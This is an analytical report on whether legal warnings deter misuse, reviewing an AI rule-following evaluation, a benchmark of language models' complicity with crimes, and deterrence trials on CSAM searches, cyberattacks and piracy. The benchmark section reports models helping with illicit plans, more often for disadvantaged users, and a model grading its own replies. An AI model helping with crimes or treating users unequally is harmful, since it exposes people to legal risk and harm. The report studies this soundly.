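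Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how closely OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec. With help from AI models, they wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 points in the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72 per cent of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent.

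The improvement is probably real, but Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The tests use everyday requests rather than attempts to trick the model, and the scores give no extra weight to important rules. With fewer than three conversations per point, it is hard to judge how a model handles any single rule. The highest-scoring model was also the grader and might have favoured its own reading of the Spec, although people checked the scoring guides against replies they had labelled themselves.

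If a rule says a model "may" tell users about the law, the model complies whether or not it does so. For example, a model that refuses to help forge a signature can explain the offence in a sentence or leave out the law entirely, and it follows the rule either way. A high compliance score therefore doesn't show how much a model tells users about the law.

### Requests drawn from real crimes

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, counted warnings directly. They had a language model turn the facts of Chinese and American court judgments into first-person accounts, then combined each account with a purpose, such as planning the crime or finding an excuse for it afterwards. They gave the resulting 5,747 instructions, covering 269 types of offence, to ten models.

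An evaluating model scored each reply on whether it withheld help with the crime, whether it offered a responsible warning or guidance, and whether it identified the legal risk recorded in the court's judgment. People checked the evaluating model's reliability. The table shows rounded percentages for six of the models, with China first and the United States second.

| Model | Withheld help | Warned or guided | Identified the legal risk |
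|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 83 / 85 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 3 |
| o3-mini | 60 / 71 | 19 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| GPT-4o | 57 / 57 | 43 / 24 | 7 / 15 |
| Mistral-3.1 | 33 / 46 | 58 / 53 | 18 / 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56 / 53 | 68 / 56 | 59 / 55 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 82 / 67 | 83 / 60 | 74 / 52 |

Refusing a request and informing the user of its legal risk are separate behaviors. In the American tests, Llama-3.1 and o3-mini withheld help most often and identified the legal risk least often. Llama-3.1 seems to have refused most requests without explanation. DeepSeek-R1 helped in nearly half of the cases but identified the legal risk in more than half.

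GPT-4o helped with about 43 per cent of the American instructions and identified the legal risk in only 15 per cent of its replies. If both rates cover all the replies, at least 28 per cent helped with the crime without identifying the legal risk, so curt refusals alone do not explain the low rate of warnings. On the same assumption, at least a quarter of Mistral-3.1's replies to the Chinese instructions both helped and warned of the legal risk. Under OpenAI's rule, a warning does not excuse helping with a plan that the user has admitted is illicit.

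OpenAI's newer models may do better. The company wrote in 2025 that its older models typically gave short, neutral refusals. From GPT-5 onwards, it said, it preferred replies that briefly explain the problem and then offer any safe help. Wang and colleagues did not test GPT-5. OpenAI also kept plain refusals for some cases, including when users openly state an illicit purpose, so the change might make little difference to instructions like these.

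Extra reasoning seems to help a model recognise the offence. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen-3 and Gemini-2.5-Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, and both identified the legal risk more often with it, in both countries. DeepSeek's reasoning model also identified the risk more often than its ordinary one, though Mistral's did so less often. Recognising the offence didn't always stop a model from helping. With reasoning, Qwen-3 identified the legal risk in 45 per cent of the American cases, up from 35 per cent without it, but it withheld help slightly less often.

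The models were also more willing to help with common, less serious offences, such as illegal gambling and disorderly conduct, than with violent crimes. Users are probably more likely to commit such offences without knowing the law, so a sentence about the law may help most in these cases.

When the instructions mentioned the user's identity, models also gave unlawful help more often to people in lower-prestige jobs in both countries, older people in China, and non-white people in the United States. Wang and colleagues warn that this may expose disadvantaged people to more legal risk. Among conventional safety training methods, fine-tuning on sample answers from several safety datasets made models more likely to help with crimes, and training them to prefer better answers over worse ones brought only limited improvement.

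Neither column shows exactly how often models told users that they would be breaking the law, because a reply that says only "this is illegal" might count as a warning but not as identifying the legal risk. The models are also well over a year old. Most importantly, the results don't show how often models give needless warnings, because every instruction was illicit. A model that warned of a crime in response to every message, including the niece's birthday request, would have scored perfectly on warnings.

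Neither Wang and colleagues nor Guo and Wolfe report how often a model mentions the law unprompted to someone who hasn't revealed an illegal purpose. Measuring that would require testing models on ordinary requests, some lawful and some not, and counting both false alarms and misses. The test should include the tenant's question about recording a call and the same question from someone whose landlord has already agreed to the recording.

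## Do legal warnings stop people from breaking the law?

Legal warnings stop some people, at least temporarily. In two Australian experiments, warnings about the police or the law cut the share of visitors who tried to enter a dubious pornography site by 17 to 25 percentage points. Police advertisements and warnings on hacked computers have had weaker or less consistent effects. All these warnings were fixed texts, so the results are only indirect evidence about the legal notes language models write in their answers.

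### What people know about the law

A notice can teach the law only to people who don't already know it, but many people seem not to. Van Rooij concluded in *Homo Juridicus* (2020), an inaugural lecture at the University of Amsterdam, that most people do not know legal rules. According to Global Relay's *What behavioral science teaches us about compliance*, school administrators also do not know education law, and doctors do not know key parts of health law.

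A 1973 mail survey of 600 Michigan residents included 22 true-or-false questions, mostly about criminal and consumer law. The average score was 15, which is what someone would average by knowing eight answers and guessing the other 14.

Darley, Robinson and Carlsmith (2001), in *Ex Ante Function of the Criminal Law*, asked 203 residents of Wisconsin, Texas, North Dakota and South Dakota about their state's criminal law. Each state's law was unusual on some point, so residents who knew the rule would have described it differently from people elsewhere. Their descriptions did not differ in this way, and tended to follow their own views of what the law ought to be.

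If people guess the law from their sense of right and wrong, they will often be wrong about acts that look harmless but are illegal. People don't need a warning to know that robbery is a crime, but someone who wants to post a funny clip in his uncle's voice might need one, and so might a tenant who wants to record her landlord. Neither has an obvious reason to look up the law. Jotwell, a site where academics review each other's work, discusses a study in which people who thought an area of law was important did not know it any better.

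Many laws on sexual deepfakes are only a few years old, so these older surveys can't show how many people know about them. A teenager may well feel that faking a nude of a classmate is wrong without knowing that it can be a crime.

### The chance of getting caught

A notice can also affect someone who already knows the law, by changing what he expects to happen to him. Van Rooij thinks the evidence that sanctions deter people is inconclusive. As the first section explained, Nagin found better evidence that people are deterred by the certainty of being caught than by the severity of the punishment.

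Doubling the chance of punishment raises the expected cost of breaking the law as much as doubling the penalty does. Whether learning about the chance or the penalty has more effect therefore depends on what people already believe. If someone thinks he has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having to pay a $10,000 fine, his expected cost is $1. Learning that the fine is really $20,000 raises that to $2, while coming to believe that the chance is 1 in 100 raises it to $100. A person who thinks he is completely anonymous has no reason to care about the penalty.

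A warning triggered by what users type can raise their estimate of the chance of being caught, even without giving a figure, because it shows that software has recognised their words and that somebody may be keeping a record. A static notice doesn't show this, since everyone sees it regardless of what they type.

Safe Online's *Deterrence and help-seeking* (2024) describes a pilot survey of 2,764 people by the Medical School Berlin. If they knew they would not be caught, 10 per cent said they might be interested in offending against adults and 2 per cent in having a sexual conversation with a child. Safe Online presents this as evidence that people break the law more readily when they feel safe from detection. But the figures aren't compared with what the same people would do if they might be caught, so they don't measure how much that risk matters.

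### Two trials on a fake fitness website

Researchers can't offer people real CSAM to test whether a warning deters them. In *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) instead used "barely legal" pornography, which features adults who look younger. They built a working fitness website for young men and placed on it a fake advertisement for a pornography site, a kind of decoy that security researchers call a honeypot.

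The advertisement drew 419 people between November 2017 and April 2019. Software randomly sent each person either straight to the site's entrance page or to one of four full-screen warnings first. The researchers counted how many clicked "enter".

| Warning | People | Tried to enter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 73% |
| Possible harm to viewers | 74 | 62% or fewer |
| Possible harm to the people shown | 65 | 62% or fewer |
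| Police may trace users' IP addresses | 81 | About 51% |
| Material may be illegal | 99 | 48% |

The warning about illegality did best, although its wording was vague. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, it read, "Viewing this material may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest." An Australian reader could not have learned from this whether viewing the material was illegal in Australia. The warning about police tracing, which didn't mention illegality, did almost as well. Fear of being noticed may therefore have mattered as much as anything people learned about the law.

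Even warnings about harm had some effect. With the weaker of the two, 62 per cent of people still tried to enter, 11 points lower than with no warning. Some people presumably leave when anything interrupts or embarrasses them. With the legality warning, the share was a further 14 points lower, perhaps because of its legal content, but the groups were so small that the difference could also be chance.

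*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) reports a second trial on the same fitness website, this one closer to the misuse of image generators. This time the fake site offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. Of roughly 29,000 visitors to the fitness site between August 2019 and March 2020, 528 clicked the advertisement.

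In the control group, which saw no warning, 61 of 102 people (60 per cent) tried to enter. A second group saw a text endorsed by Australia's eSafety Commissioner: "It's a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18." In that group, 76 of 177 (43 per cent) tried to enter. A third group saw the same text with a nine-second animation in which a man uploads a picture and the police arrest him, and 94 of 249 (38 per cent) tried to enter. Significantly fewer people tried to enter with either warning than with none, but the two warnings did not differ significantly from each other. The text alone prevented about one attempt for every six people who saw it.

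These figures probably overstate the effect of the legal message a little. People who saw a warning could leave at the warning or at the entrance page, while the control group could leave only at the entrance page. Some visitors will leave at any extra page, whatever is written on it. In *A Timely Exploratory Study of Young Adults' Psychosexual Responses*, which is about Britain's age checks for pornography, some participants watched less because the checks felt like "too much effort". A trial could separate the effect of the message from the effect of the extra page by showing the control group a neutral page, such as a note that they are leaving the fitness site.

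The warning seems to have deterred mainly hesitant visitors. Among people who clicked past the text and reached the entrance page, 78 per cent tried to enter, compared with 64 per cent of the control group who reached that page. This difference would be expected if the more hesitant visitors had already left.

The warning also deterred people from conduct it did not describe, since the site asked for pictures of women and the warning covered only people who look under 18. Someone planning to upload a picture of his 30-year-old former girlfriend learned nothing about the laws against sharing it without her consent, and could even have found the warning reassuring. Prichard and colleagues suggest that some visitors feared the site itself contained CSAM. They treat this wider effect as a benefit, which it probably was on a site like this one, but on a general image generator it could discourage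 lawful uses.

CrimeSolutions rates these warnings "Effective", which means that a similar programme is likely to achieve its goal. The stated goal is to reduce access to CSAM, but both trials measured only a single click on a page that didn't lead to any content, and neither observed anyone looking for CSAM.

### The warning on Pornhub

A much larger dataset comes from people who did search for terms associated with CSAM. In 2021 Pornhub began showing a warning to British users who typed such terms. In March 2022 it added reThink, a chatbot that referred these users to Stop It Now, a confidential helpline. The chatbot chose from pre-written replies, so it was not generative AI.

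*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) examined nearly 2.2 million sessions from May 2022 to April 2023 in which a search triggered at least one warning. In almost 82 per cent of them, the user triggered only one. *Faithfull Paper Chatbots*, published by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the charity that runs the helpline, says one message "was enough" to stop the searches in those sessions.

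The 82 per cent figure can't show that, because nobody knows how many sessions would have contained only one flagged search without a warning. The evaluators had no data from before the warning began, and no comparison group of users who typed the same terms without seeing it. The warning could account for about seven percentage points if the share would have been 75 per cent without it, but for none if the share would have been 82 per cent anyway.

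There are reasons to expect a high share even without a warning. Some of the trigger terms were ambiguous, and one user told the chatbot that he had searched for "child" by accident. Many others complained that they weren't getting the results they had searched for. A user who gets no results has little reason to repeat the search, whether or not there is a legal warning.

The figure also counts sessions rather than people. The site recognised returning users by a browser cookie, so someone who came back on another device or in a private window counted as new. Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge that some users may have looked elsewhere.

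The trend over time is somewhat better evidence. Flagged searches made up 0.101 per cent of all searches in July 2021, when there was only the warning, and 0.080 per cent in July 2022, when the chatbot was also running. In July 2023 the operators switched the chatbot off for about a month, and the share was 0.088 per cent. The charity emphasises this rise, but the written warning stayed up throughout, so this comparison tests the chatbot, not the legal warning. The operators had also changed the warning's wording twice in the preceding two months. When they switched the chatbot back on in August, the share did not differ significantly from its level before the chatbot's launch, though they had only a few weeks of data.

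The chatbot led to 490 visits to the helpline's website, about one for every 5,700 times it appeared. At least 46 people contacted the helpline after seeing the chatbot or the warning. Requests for information fell during the project, possibly because the same users kept seeing the same message.

In *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, researchers interviewed people who had viewed such images. Most had never seen an online warning, and those who had seen one went ahead anyway. This does not show that warnings fail, because anyone who had stopped at a warning would not have been in the sample.

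### Hackers and buyers of attacks

Most people feel far less disgust at computer crime than at CSAM, which may make it a better guide to everyday misuse of AI.

*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon et al., 2014) describes two experiments, which used 86 and 502 computers set up to attract hackers. Some of the computers displayed a warning banner to anyone who broke in. The banner shortened break-ins but did not reduce their number or make intruders leave immediately. The intruders saw the warning only after they had broken in, whereas an AI system can warn users before they have done anything unlawful.

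*The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) mentions the serious criticism that such experiments can't distinguish human hackers from automated programs. The threat of prosecution can't deter a program, so if many of the break-ins are automated, they could hide an effect on people.

Their own study is about denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer or network with traffic until legitimate users can't reach it. Websites called booters sell these attacks cheaply, often to young people who play online games. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements to tell people in the UK who searched for booters that such attacks are illegal.

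During those months the number of attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets kept rising. Ben Collier, one of the researchers who found this, said in the University of Cambridge's *Prevention better than cure* that the advertisements seemed to work like "a little tap on the shoulder", but that they might not work on people who were already involved. This fits the idea that a legal notice is most useful to someone who is curious but undecided.

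The British result may not be due to the advertisements alone. In the same period, the agency's officers also visited suspected buyers at home and invited them to workshops, and a police visit raises the perceived chance of punishment far more than an advertisement does.

Moneva and Leukfeldt evaluated seven later campaigns in the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. They compared the change in attacks on each country during its campaign with the change in similar countries that had no campaign. Five campaigns had no statistically significant effect. Attacks fell by 36 per cent during the Portuguese campaign and rose by 30 per cent during the second Dutch one.

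It would be odd for the same kind of advertisement to discourage the Portuguese and encourage the Dutch, so one or both findings may be flukes. With seven tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, there is about a 30 per cent chance of at least one significant result even if no campaign has any effect.

The method could also have missed a real effect. The researchers knew which country each attack had hit, but not where the buyer lived. In records from one booter, 48 per cent of attacks on Dutch targets came from within the Netherlands. If that share is typical, a campaign that cut Dutch buyers' attacks by a fifth would reduce attacks on the Netherlands by only about a tenth, a drop that is easy to miss in data that vary so much from week to week. Some of the advertisements also appealed to fellow gamers' disapproval instead of the law, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of a legal warning.

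### Would a warning in an AI tool work as well?

The visitors in the Australian trials could easily give up because they had only clicked on an advertisement they noticed on a fitness website, and they could find lawful pornography elsewhere within seconds. Someone who opens a voice-cloning tool to make a particular clip of a particular person has a plan and no obvious substitute for the clip. I expect a warning to stop fewer such people, but the trials don't show whether it would.

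Someone who sees a warning may also try a different tool. Neither Australian trial followed people after they left, so some may have gone to another site. Customers can switch quickly, as they did in the market for denial-of-service attacks. When the FBI closed two of the three largest booters, the sites that sell these attacks, in December 2018, recorded attacks fell by about a third for ten weeks, but the third large booter then took about 60 per cent of the recovering market.

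Displacement matters less when a warning has taught the user something. If the cousin learns that he needs his uncle's permission, he still knows it when he uses another company's tool. The former business partner, who already knew the law and worried only about being noticed, can look for a provider that keeps fewer records.

The Australian trials also do not establish how long an effect lasts or whether it extends to women. *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) offers some evidence on both from a randomised trial on Pigg Party, a Japanese chat app. A machine-learning model flagged more than 24,000 users as likely to break the app's rules on sexual grooming or to become victims. Some of these users received a message saying that their behaviour resembled that of people who had run into trouble,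 and reminding them not to share contact details, arrange to meet or send pictures of themselves.

Among users with female avatars, the rate of violations was 22 per cent lower than in the control group in the first two weeks, and still 14 per cent lower in weeks nine to twelve. The message had no significant effect on users with male avatars. It also had no significant effect on users who received it three times, whatever their avatar.

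This result is encouraging about how long a warning's effect can last, but less so about whether warnings deter offenders. The message cited the app's rules, not the law, and for many female users it was advice on how to protect themselves. Men, whom the researchers considered more likely to be predators, did not respond. Takano and colleagues suggest telling men plainly that luring a minor is a crime in Japan even if the minor consents, because some people seem not to know this. The Australian warnings give the suggestion some support, since they did mention crime or arrest and their readers were probably almost all men.

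Another limitation is that Prichard and colleagues could not recruit anyone under 18, for legal and ethical reasons, though they expect their results to apply to 15- to 17-year-olds. They also cite a 2011 thesis in which adolescents rated the warning that "police may be called" as less effective than adults did, possibly because they found it less believable. A provider that wants to reach the teenager with the classmate's photograph would do better to state the law than to make a threat he may not believe.

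Most AI misuse carries less stigma than viewing CSAM, and it is hard to say whether that would make warnings more or less effective. A man who sees a warning about CSAM may be afraid of what his family would think, while a man who clones a colleague's voice for a joke has much less to fear. But the man cloning the voice is also less likely to know that any law applies, so he can learn more from a warning. The existing trials can't separate these effects because none of them recorded what people knew beforehand.

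A provider could test fairly easily whether legal warnings deter its users. When its detector flags a request that the provider would normally carry out, the provider could randomly give the user a legal notice, a neutral pause of the same length, or neither. It could ask a sample of these users what they think the law is, then check over several months whether users return with similar requests. It would still not see what they did on other services or with the finished clip.

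### Was Newsom right about SB 11?

In both Australian trials, a warning dissuaded a substantial minority of people who were about to do something dubious, though even the most successful warning left 38 per cent of its readers trying to enter the site. The trials were already several years old when Newsom vetoed SB 11. His reason was that it was unclear whether a warning would be enough to dissuade wrongdoers. He was too pessimistic if he doubted that warnings can work at all, but right if he meant that many people would carry on regardless.

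His doubt was much more reasonable when applied to SB 11 itself. The Australian warnings filled the screen while visitors were deciding whether to continue, and those who continued had to dismiss them first. The final version of SB 11 would have put the warning behind a link. Suppose that 1,000 people planned to misuse a tool and one in 50 opened the link. If the warning worked as well on those 20 people as the Australian text did on visitors, it would stop about three of them.

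The July 2025 draft required providers to show the warning before a user's first session, which was closer to what the researchers tested. Even so, a user might see the warning weeks before he thought of imitating anyone.

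## When does informing a user become threatening one?

A legal notice becomes a threat when the provider announces an action it will take itself to stop the user. If the provider only reports what the law is, or what the police or an injured person might do, it is informing or warning the user. Many real notices do both. Firm wording sometimes works better than gentle wording, but a provider that relies on it will be tempted to exaggerate how often it catches or reports people.

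### Warnings and threats

Shouting "One more step and you're dead" at a hiker is a warning if a loose rock is hanging over the path, but a threat if the speaker has a gun and wants the hiker to stop. The difference is that the speaker would cause the death only in the second case.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick analysed threats in his 1969 essay "Coercion". Most later writers have either agreed with his account or responded to it, according to E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?*. For Nozick, a speaker coerces a listener into not doing something only if several conditions hold. The speaker knowingly threatens to do something if the listener goes ahead. The threat makes going ahead a substantially worse option than holding back. The speaker makes the threat to stop the listener, and intends the listener to realise this. The listener then holds back because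 of what he knows to be a threat. If he ignores it, the speaker has threatened him but not coerced him.

Under the condition about purpose, one case falls between a warning and a threat. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) points out that US federal law requires online providers to report apparent CSAM to the CyberTipline, a national reporting centre. A provider that tells users about this duty is announcing something it will do itself, but this is closer to a warning than a threat because the provider would have to report them even if the announcement deterred nobody. A provider may mention the duty both to be open about it and to frighten people, and users can't tell which motive matters more.

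A warning that an account will be suspended is harder to classify, because the answer depends on the baseline we compare the suspension with. Nozick would ask whether the announced consequence is worse than what would happen in the normal and expected course of events. If everyone knows that a voice-cloning service closes the accounts of people who clone voices without permission, mentioning this is just a reminder. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, describes Harry Frankfurt's objection that this baseline is often unstable. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is making them a poorer offer, not threatening them. Frankfurt instead compares the consequence with what would happen if the speaker did nothing. The user would then keep the account, so by this test the announcement is a threat even if the rule has been in the terms of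 service for years.

Frankfurt's test seems more useful for AI providers. Few users read the terms, so their expectations are a poor guide to whether a provider is threatening them.

Both tests look at what changes for the listener. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, says that the vast majority of recent theories follow Nozick. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* contrasts these theories with others that focus on the person doing the coercing. That person's abilities matter here. A company that holds a user's name, payment details and conversations can carry out a threat to suspend or report him. The developer of a free voice-cloning program that runs on the user's own computer could display the same threat, but would probably never know what the user made.

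Calling a notice a threat doesn't show that it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* gives "violators will be prosecuted" as an example of a conditional threat, and few people object to such signs if they are true. Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes coercion from manipulation. A provider that invents a risk of prosecution to scare its users both threatens and deceives them, and the deception is much harder to defend.

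### One notice in four versions

Suppose a detector flags the cousin's upload of his uncle's voicemail greeting, and the cousin says he wants to post the clip publicly. The provider could show him any of these texts.

| Version | Text | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Information | "In Tennessee, people can sue someone who knowingly publishes their voice without authorisation. Some parody is exempt." | The provider describes the law in general |
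| Warning | "If you post this clip without your uncle's permission, he could sue you." | The text is now about the cousin, and someone else would impose the consequence |
| Stated penalty | "If you post this clip without your uncle's permission, we will suspend your account. You can appeal." | The provider would impose the consequence |
| Aggressive threat | "We are watching what you make. Post this clip and we will close your account and report you to the police." | The provider implies constant surveillance, promises a police report and offers no appeal |

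The cousin has to work out from the information whether the law applies to him. The warning spares him that step, but it is closer to legal advice. It also omits the exception for parody, so it may be wrong about a clip that makes fun of his uncle's driving.

If the provider states the penalty in order to stop the cousin, it is making a threat in Nozick's sense. Its message may still be the most reliable of the four texts, because the provider decides whether to suspend him. But the message doesn't mention the law, and the cousin could easily assume that whatever the provider forbids is illegal.

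The aggressive threat adds no legal information. It is also very unlikely to be carried out, since a provider has little reason to call the police about a joke mocking a relative.

The speaker matters as much as the wording. "I could sue you" would be a threat from the uncle, but "he could sue you" is a warning from the provider. A chat model that writes the notice as part of its answer can warn the cousin about a lawsuit, but it should not tell him that the company will report him, because it would be guessing what the company's staff will decide. Providers should state their own penalties in fixed text that someone has checked against what the company does.

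### Google's new search message

Since 2013, Google has displayed a box above its search results when it classifies a search as seeking CSAM. In most countries, the old text said that the material was illegal, but it focused on where to report it, which is of limited use to someone looking for it. In 2024, Google held a workshop with ten outside specialists to redesign the box. The new version still says that the material is illegal, but it says more about harm and consequences and displays links to anonymous help most prominently. Google introduced it in eleven regions on 12 February 2025.

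Umbach and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, measured how many search sessions with at least one such search contained another. They used a difference-in-differences analysis, as Moneva and Leukfeldt did to compare countries with and without advertisements about cyberattacks. If, hypothetically, repeat searches fell from 50 to 45 per cent of sessions where Google changed the message, and from 50 to 49 per cent elsewhere, the estimated effect would be a reduction of four percentage points. This assumes that the percentage would have changed by the same amount in both groups if Google had changed nothing.

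The main analysis covered 696,653 sessions in nine countries that received the new box and 371,673 in five comparison countries. The new message cut the share of sessions with a repeat search by 3.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0). In an analysis limited to European countries, the reduction was 5.6 points.

The 3.8-point figure is the advantage of the new message over the old one. Nine countries had a box both before and after the launch. The other five (Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland) never had one and served only to show how searches would have changed anyway. The study therefore gives no estimate of what either message achieves compared with no message.

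The result also doesn't show that kindness works better than firmness, because Google changed the wording, the layout and the links together. Both versions told people that the material was illegal. If anything, the new text put more emphasis on the consequences for the person searching, while also offering a way out.

The researchers had only about three weeks of data from before the change, a short period for judging whether trends were parallel. They also compared people in the same countries who searched in different languages, but dropped this analysis because the trends were not parallel. In one week, news stories in Denmark and Austria probably brought many curious searchers into the comparison group. The data covered single sessions on one search engine, so the researchers could not tell whether people who stopped came back the next day or went elsewhere.

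People clicked on the links to help in only 0.73 per cent of sessions. In Britain, where the old box already had a help button, the share rose from 0.5 to 1.7 per cent in the month after the redesign.

### Nine messages on Tor

*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) separates wording from layout much better. The team worked with Ahmia, a search engine for websites on Tor, a network designed to keep its users anonymous. Ahmia blocks searches containing any of 1,281 terms associated with CSAM and shows a page linking to an anonymous self-help programme.

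For 70 days from 1 September 2025, the page carried one of nine texts. A neutral text described the programme. The other eight covered four themes, each with a negative and a positive version: illegality, harm to children, the reader's ability to get help, and the reader's distress. The negative text on illegality, for example, told readers that viewing such images "puts you at risk of arrest" and could make them lose their job or relationships. The positive one told them that professional help might reduce that risk. Both are warnings in the philosophical sense, because Ahmia would not make the arrest.

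On most days everyone saw the same text, but on seven days Ahmia chose a text at random after each blocked search. The best evidence comes from those seven days, which produced 162,873 warnings. The neutral text led to a click on a help link 12.17 per cent of the time. All eight other texts led to more clicks, with odds ratios from 1.12 to 1.76 relative to the neutral text, which correspond to click rates of about 13 to 20 per cent.

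The negative text about harm to children did best, followed by the positive version. The texts on illegality and on getting help were in the middle, and those on distress did worst. Over the whole campaign, the odds ratios ranged from 1.11 to 1.60, with the negative harm text again highest. The positive and negative versions differed only modestly, too little to conclude that frightening people works better than encouraging them.

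The new layout also affected how often people clicked. The old page stacked several panels that looked like search results, while the new one put a single message about the self-help programme at the top. Before the campaign, 8.73 per cent of warnings led to a click. With neutral text on the new page, the rate rose to 12.17 per cent, even though the old text was warmer and promised that the programme was secure, anonymous and free. Ó Ciardha and colleagues treat this difference as a tentative estimate of the layout's effect. The average click rate during the campaign was 15.67 per cent, so the layout may account for about half of the improvement.

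Wording made no detectable difference to how many searches were for banned terms. Compared with the neutral text, the odds ratios for the other conditions ranged from 0.94 to 1.05, a variation well within chance (p = 0.77). The odds of such a search also didn't clearly change at the start of the campaign (odds ratio 0.92, confidence interval 0.75 to 1.13). The redesign could have reduced them by as much as a quarter or raised them by as much as an eighth.

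The study was a weak test of deterrence. Ahmia can't track individual users, and they see the message only after their first banned search, so its wording could affect only later searches. Everyone who made a banned search saw some kind of warning, so the study couldn't test whether warnings deter at all.

A threat's credibility also depends on the setting. Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that warnings about tracing are less credible on Tor, where users know that investigators can't simply look up their IP addresses. An AI provider that knows its paying customers' names can make a much more believable threat, and can do more harm if the threat is false.

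Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026), a report on the same project, includes a separate survey in which more than 6,000 people who search for CSAM answered questions about warnings. Of those who had seen a warning, 17 per cent said they had clicked for help or information, and three in four said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. The second figure combines reflection with change, which is harder, and doesn't show how many people did each.

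### Help or deterrence?

*The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches more directly, using the same kind of fake "barely legal" pornography site as the trials described in the previous section. When 474 men aged 18 to 30 tried to visit the site, the researchers randomly sent each man either straight to it or first to one of three messages: a deterrent message with an image, a therapeutic message with an image, or a therapeutic message without one.

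About three-quarters of the men who saw no message tried to enter the site, compared with 35 to 47 per cent of those who saw one. Relative to seeing no message, the odds of not trying to enter were 5.02 times as high with the deterrent message, 4.06 times as high with the therapeutic text alone and 3.05 times as high with the therapeutic text and an image. Adding an image didn't make the therapeutic text more effective.

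The fairest comparison is between the two messages with images. About 35 per cent of the 117 men shown the deterrent message tried to enter, compared with about 47 per cent of the 137 shown the therapeutic one. This 12-point gap is on the borderline of statistical significance, so it is modest evidence for firm wording. But the therapeutic messages were fairly close in effectiveness, and they offered something useful to men who wanted to stop.

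People's opinions of messages don't always match how they respond to them. Umbach and colleagues describe a study in which participants rated messages about illegality and harm as the best deterrents, and messages that reduced distress and built confidence as more likely to make people seek help. On Ahmia, the texts about distress attracted the fewest extra clicks. A provider that asks users which wording they prefer may therefore choose a less effective message.

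### When firm wording backfires

Reactance is resistance to a message that people feel as pressure on their freedom. In *Psychological Reactance to Anti-Piracy Messages Explained by Gender and Attitudes*, Whitman, Murad and Cox (2024) tested two threatening messages and one educational message on 962 adults. One of the threatening messages reduced women's intention to pirate films and television by more than half but increased men's by 18 per cent. The educational message had no significant effect on men or women.

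This seems to conflict with the Australian trials, in which legal warnings kept many young men away from a pornography site. One difference is that the piracy study measured stated intentions, while the Australian trials recorded behavior. Another is that many people see nothing wrong with piracy, so they may resent a threat more than someone who is already embarrassed about what he is looking for. If that resentment explains the conflicting results, the piracy study is the better guide to users like the cousin, who thinks his clip is a harmless joke.

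Tax authorities have tested firm letters on a far larger scale. Antinyan and Asatryan's *Nudging for Tax Compliance*, a meta-analysis, combined about a thousand estimates from more than 40 randomised trials. Appeals to taxpayers' sense of morality did no better on average than neutral letters. Letters about audits and penalties raised the probability of complying by only 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more than letters without a deterrent message. The effects were weaker in the long run, and selective publication had somewhat inflated the reported results.

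A tax authority is unusually well placed to make threats, because it knows who the taxpayer is and can order the audit itself. If its letters have only a modest effect, a provider shouldn't expect much from stern warnings about lawsuits it has no power to bring. The provider might do better with penalties it can impose, such as suspension.

### What providers say about reporting users

OpenAI's statements about calling the police have become firmer. In 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said that the company "may refer" a case to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. At the time, it was not referring self-harm cases, for privacy reasons. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026, no longer says "may". It says the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible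 risk of harm to others". Software flags the conversations and trained staff review them.

Between these two statements, an attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, exposed the weakness of the older criteria. OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to a Canadian minister that the company had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 but had not told the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning. She added that the company would report the same account today under its revised criteria. A notice that accurately described the company's practice in June 2025 would therefore be out of date now.

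OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to charges or how many conversations it had examined. O'Leary's letter mentions hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI would have referred roughly one user in a million, or fewer, over those three months. The risk of referral is obviously much higher for someone who describes a planned murder, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how many users do so.

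*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, contacted the police about two users within about six weeks. In August a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. He later said he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by early September. The other user, a woman in Florida, told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office. She now faces a second-degree felony charge, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). The sheriff said she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

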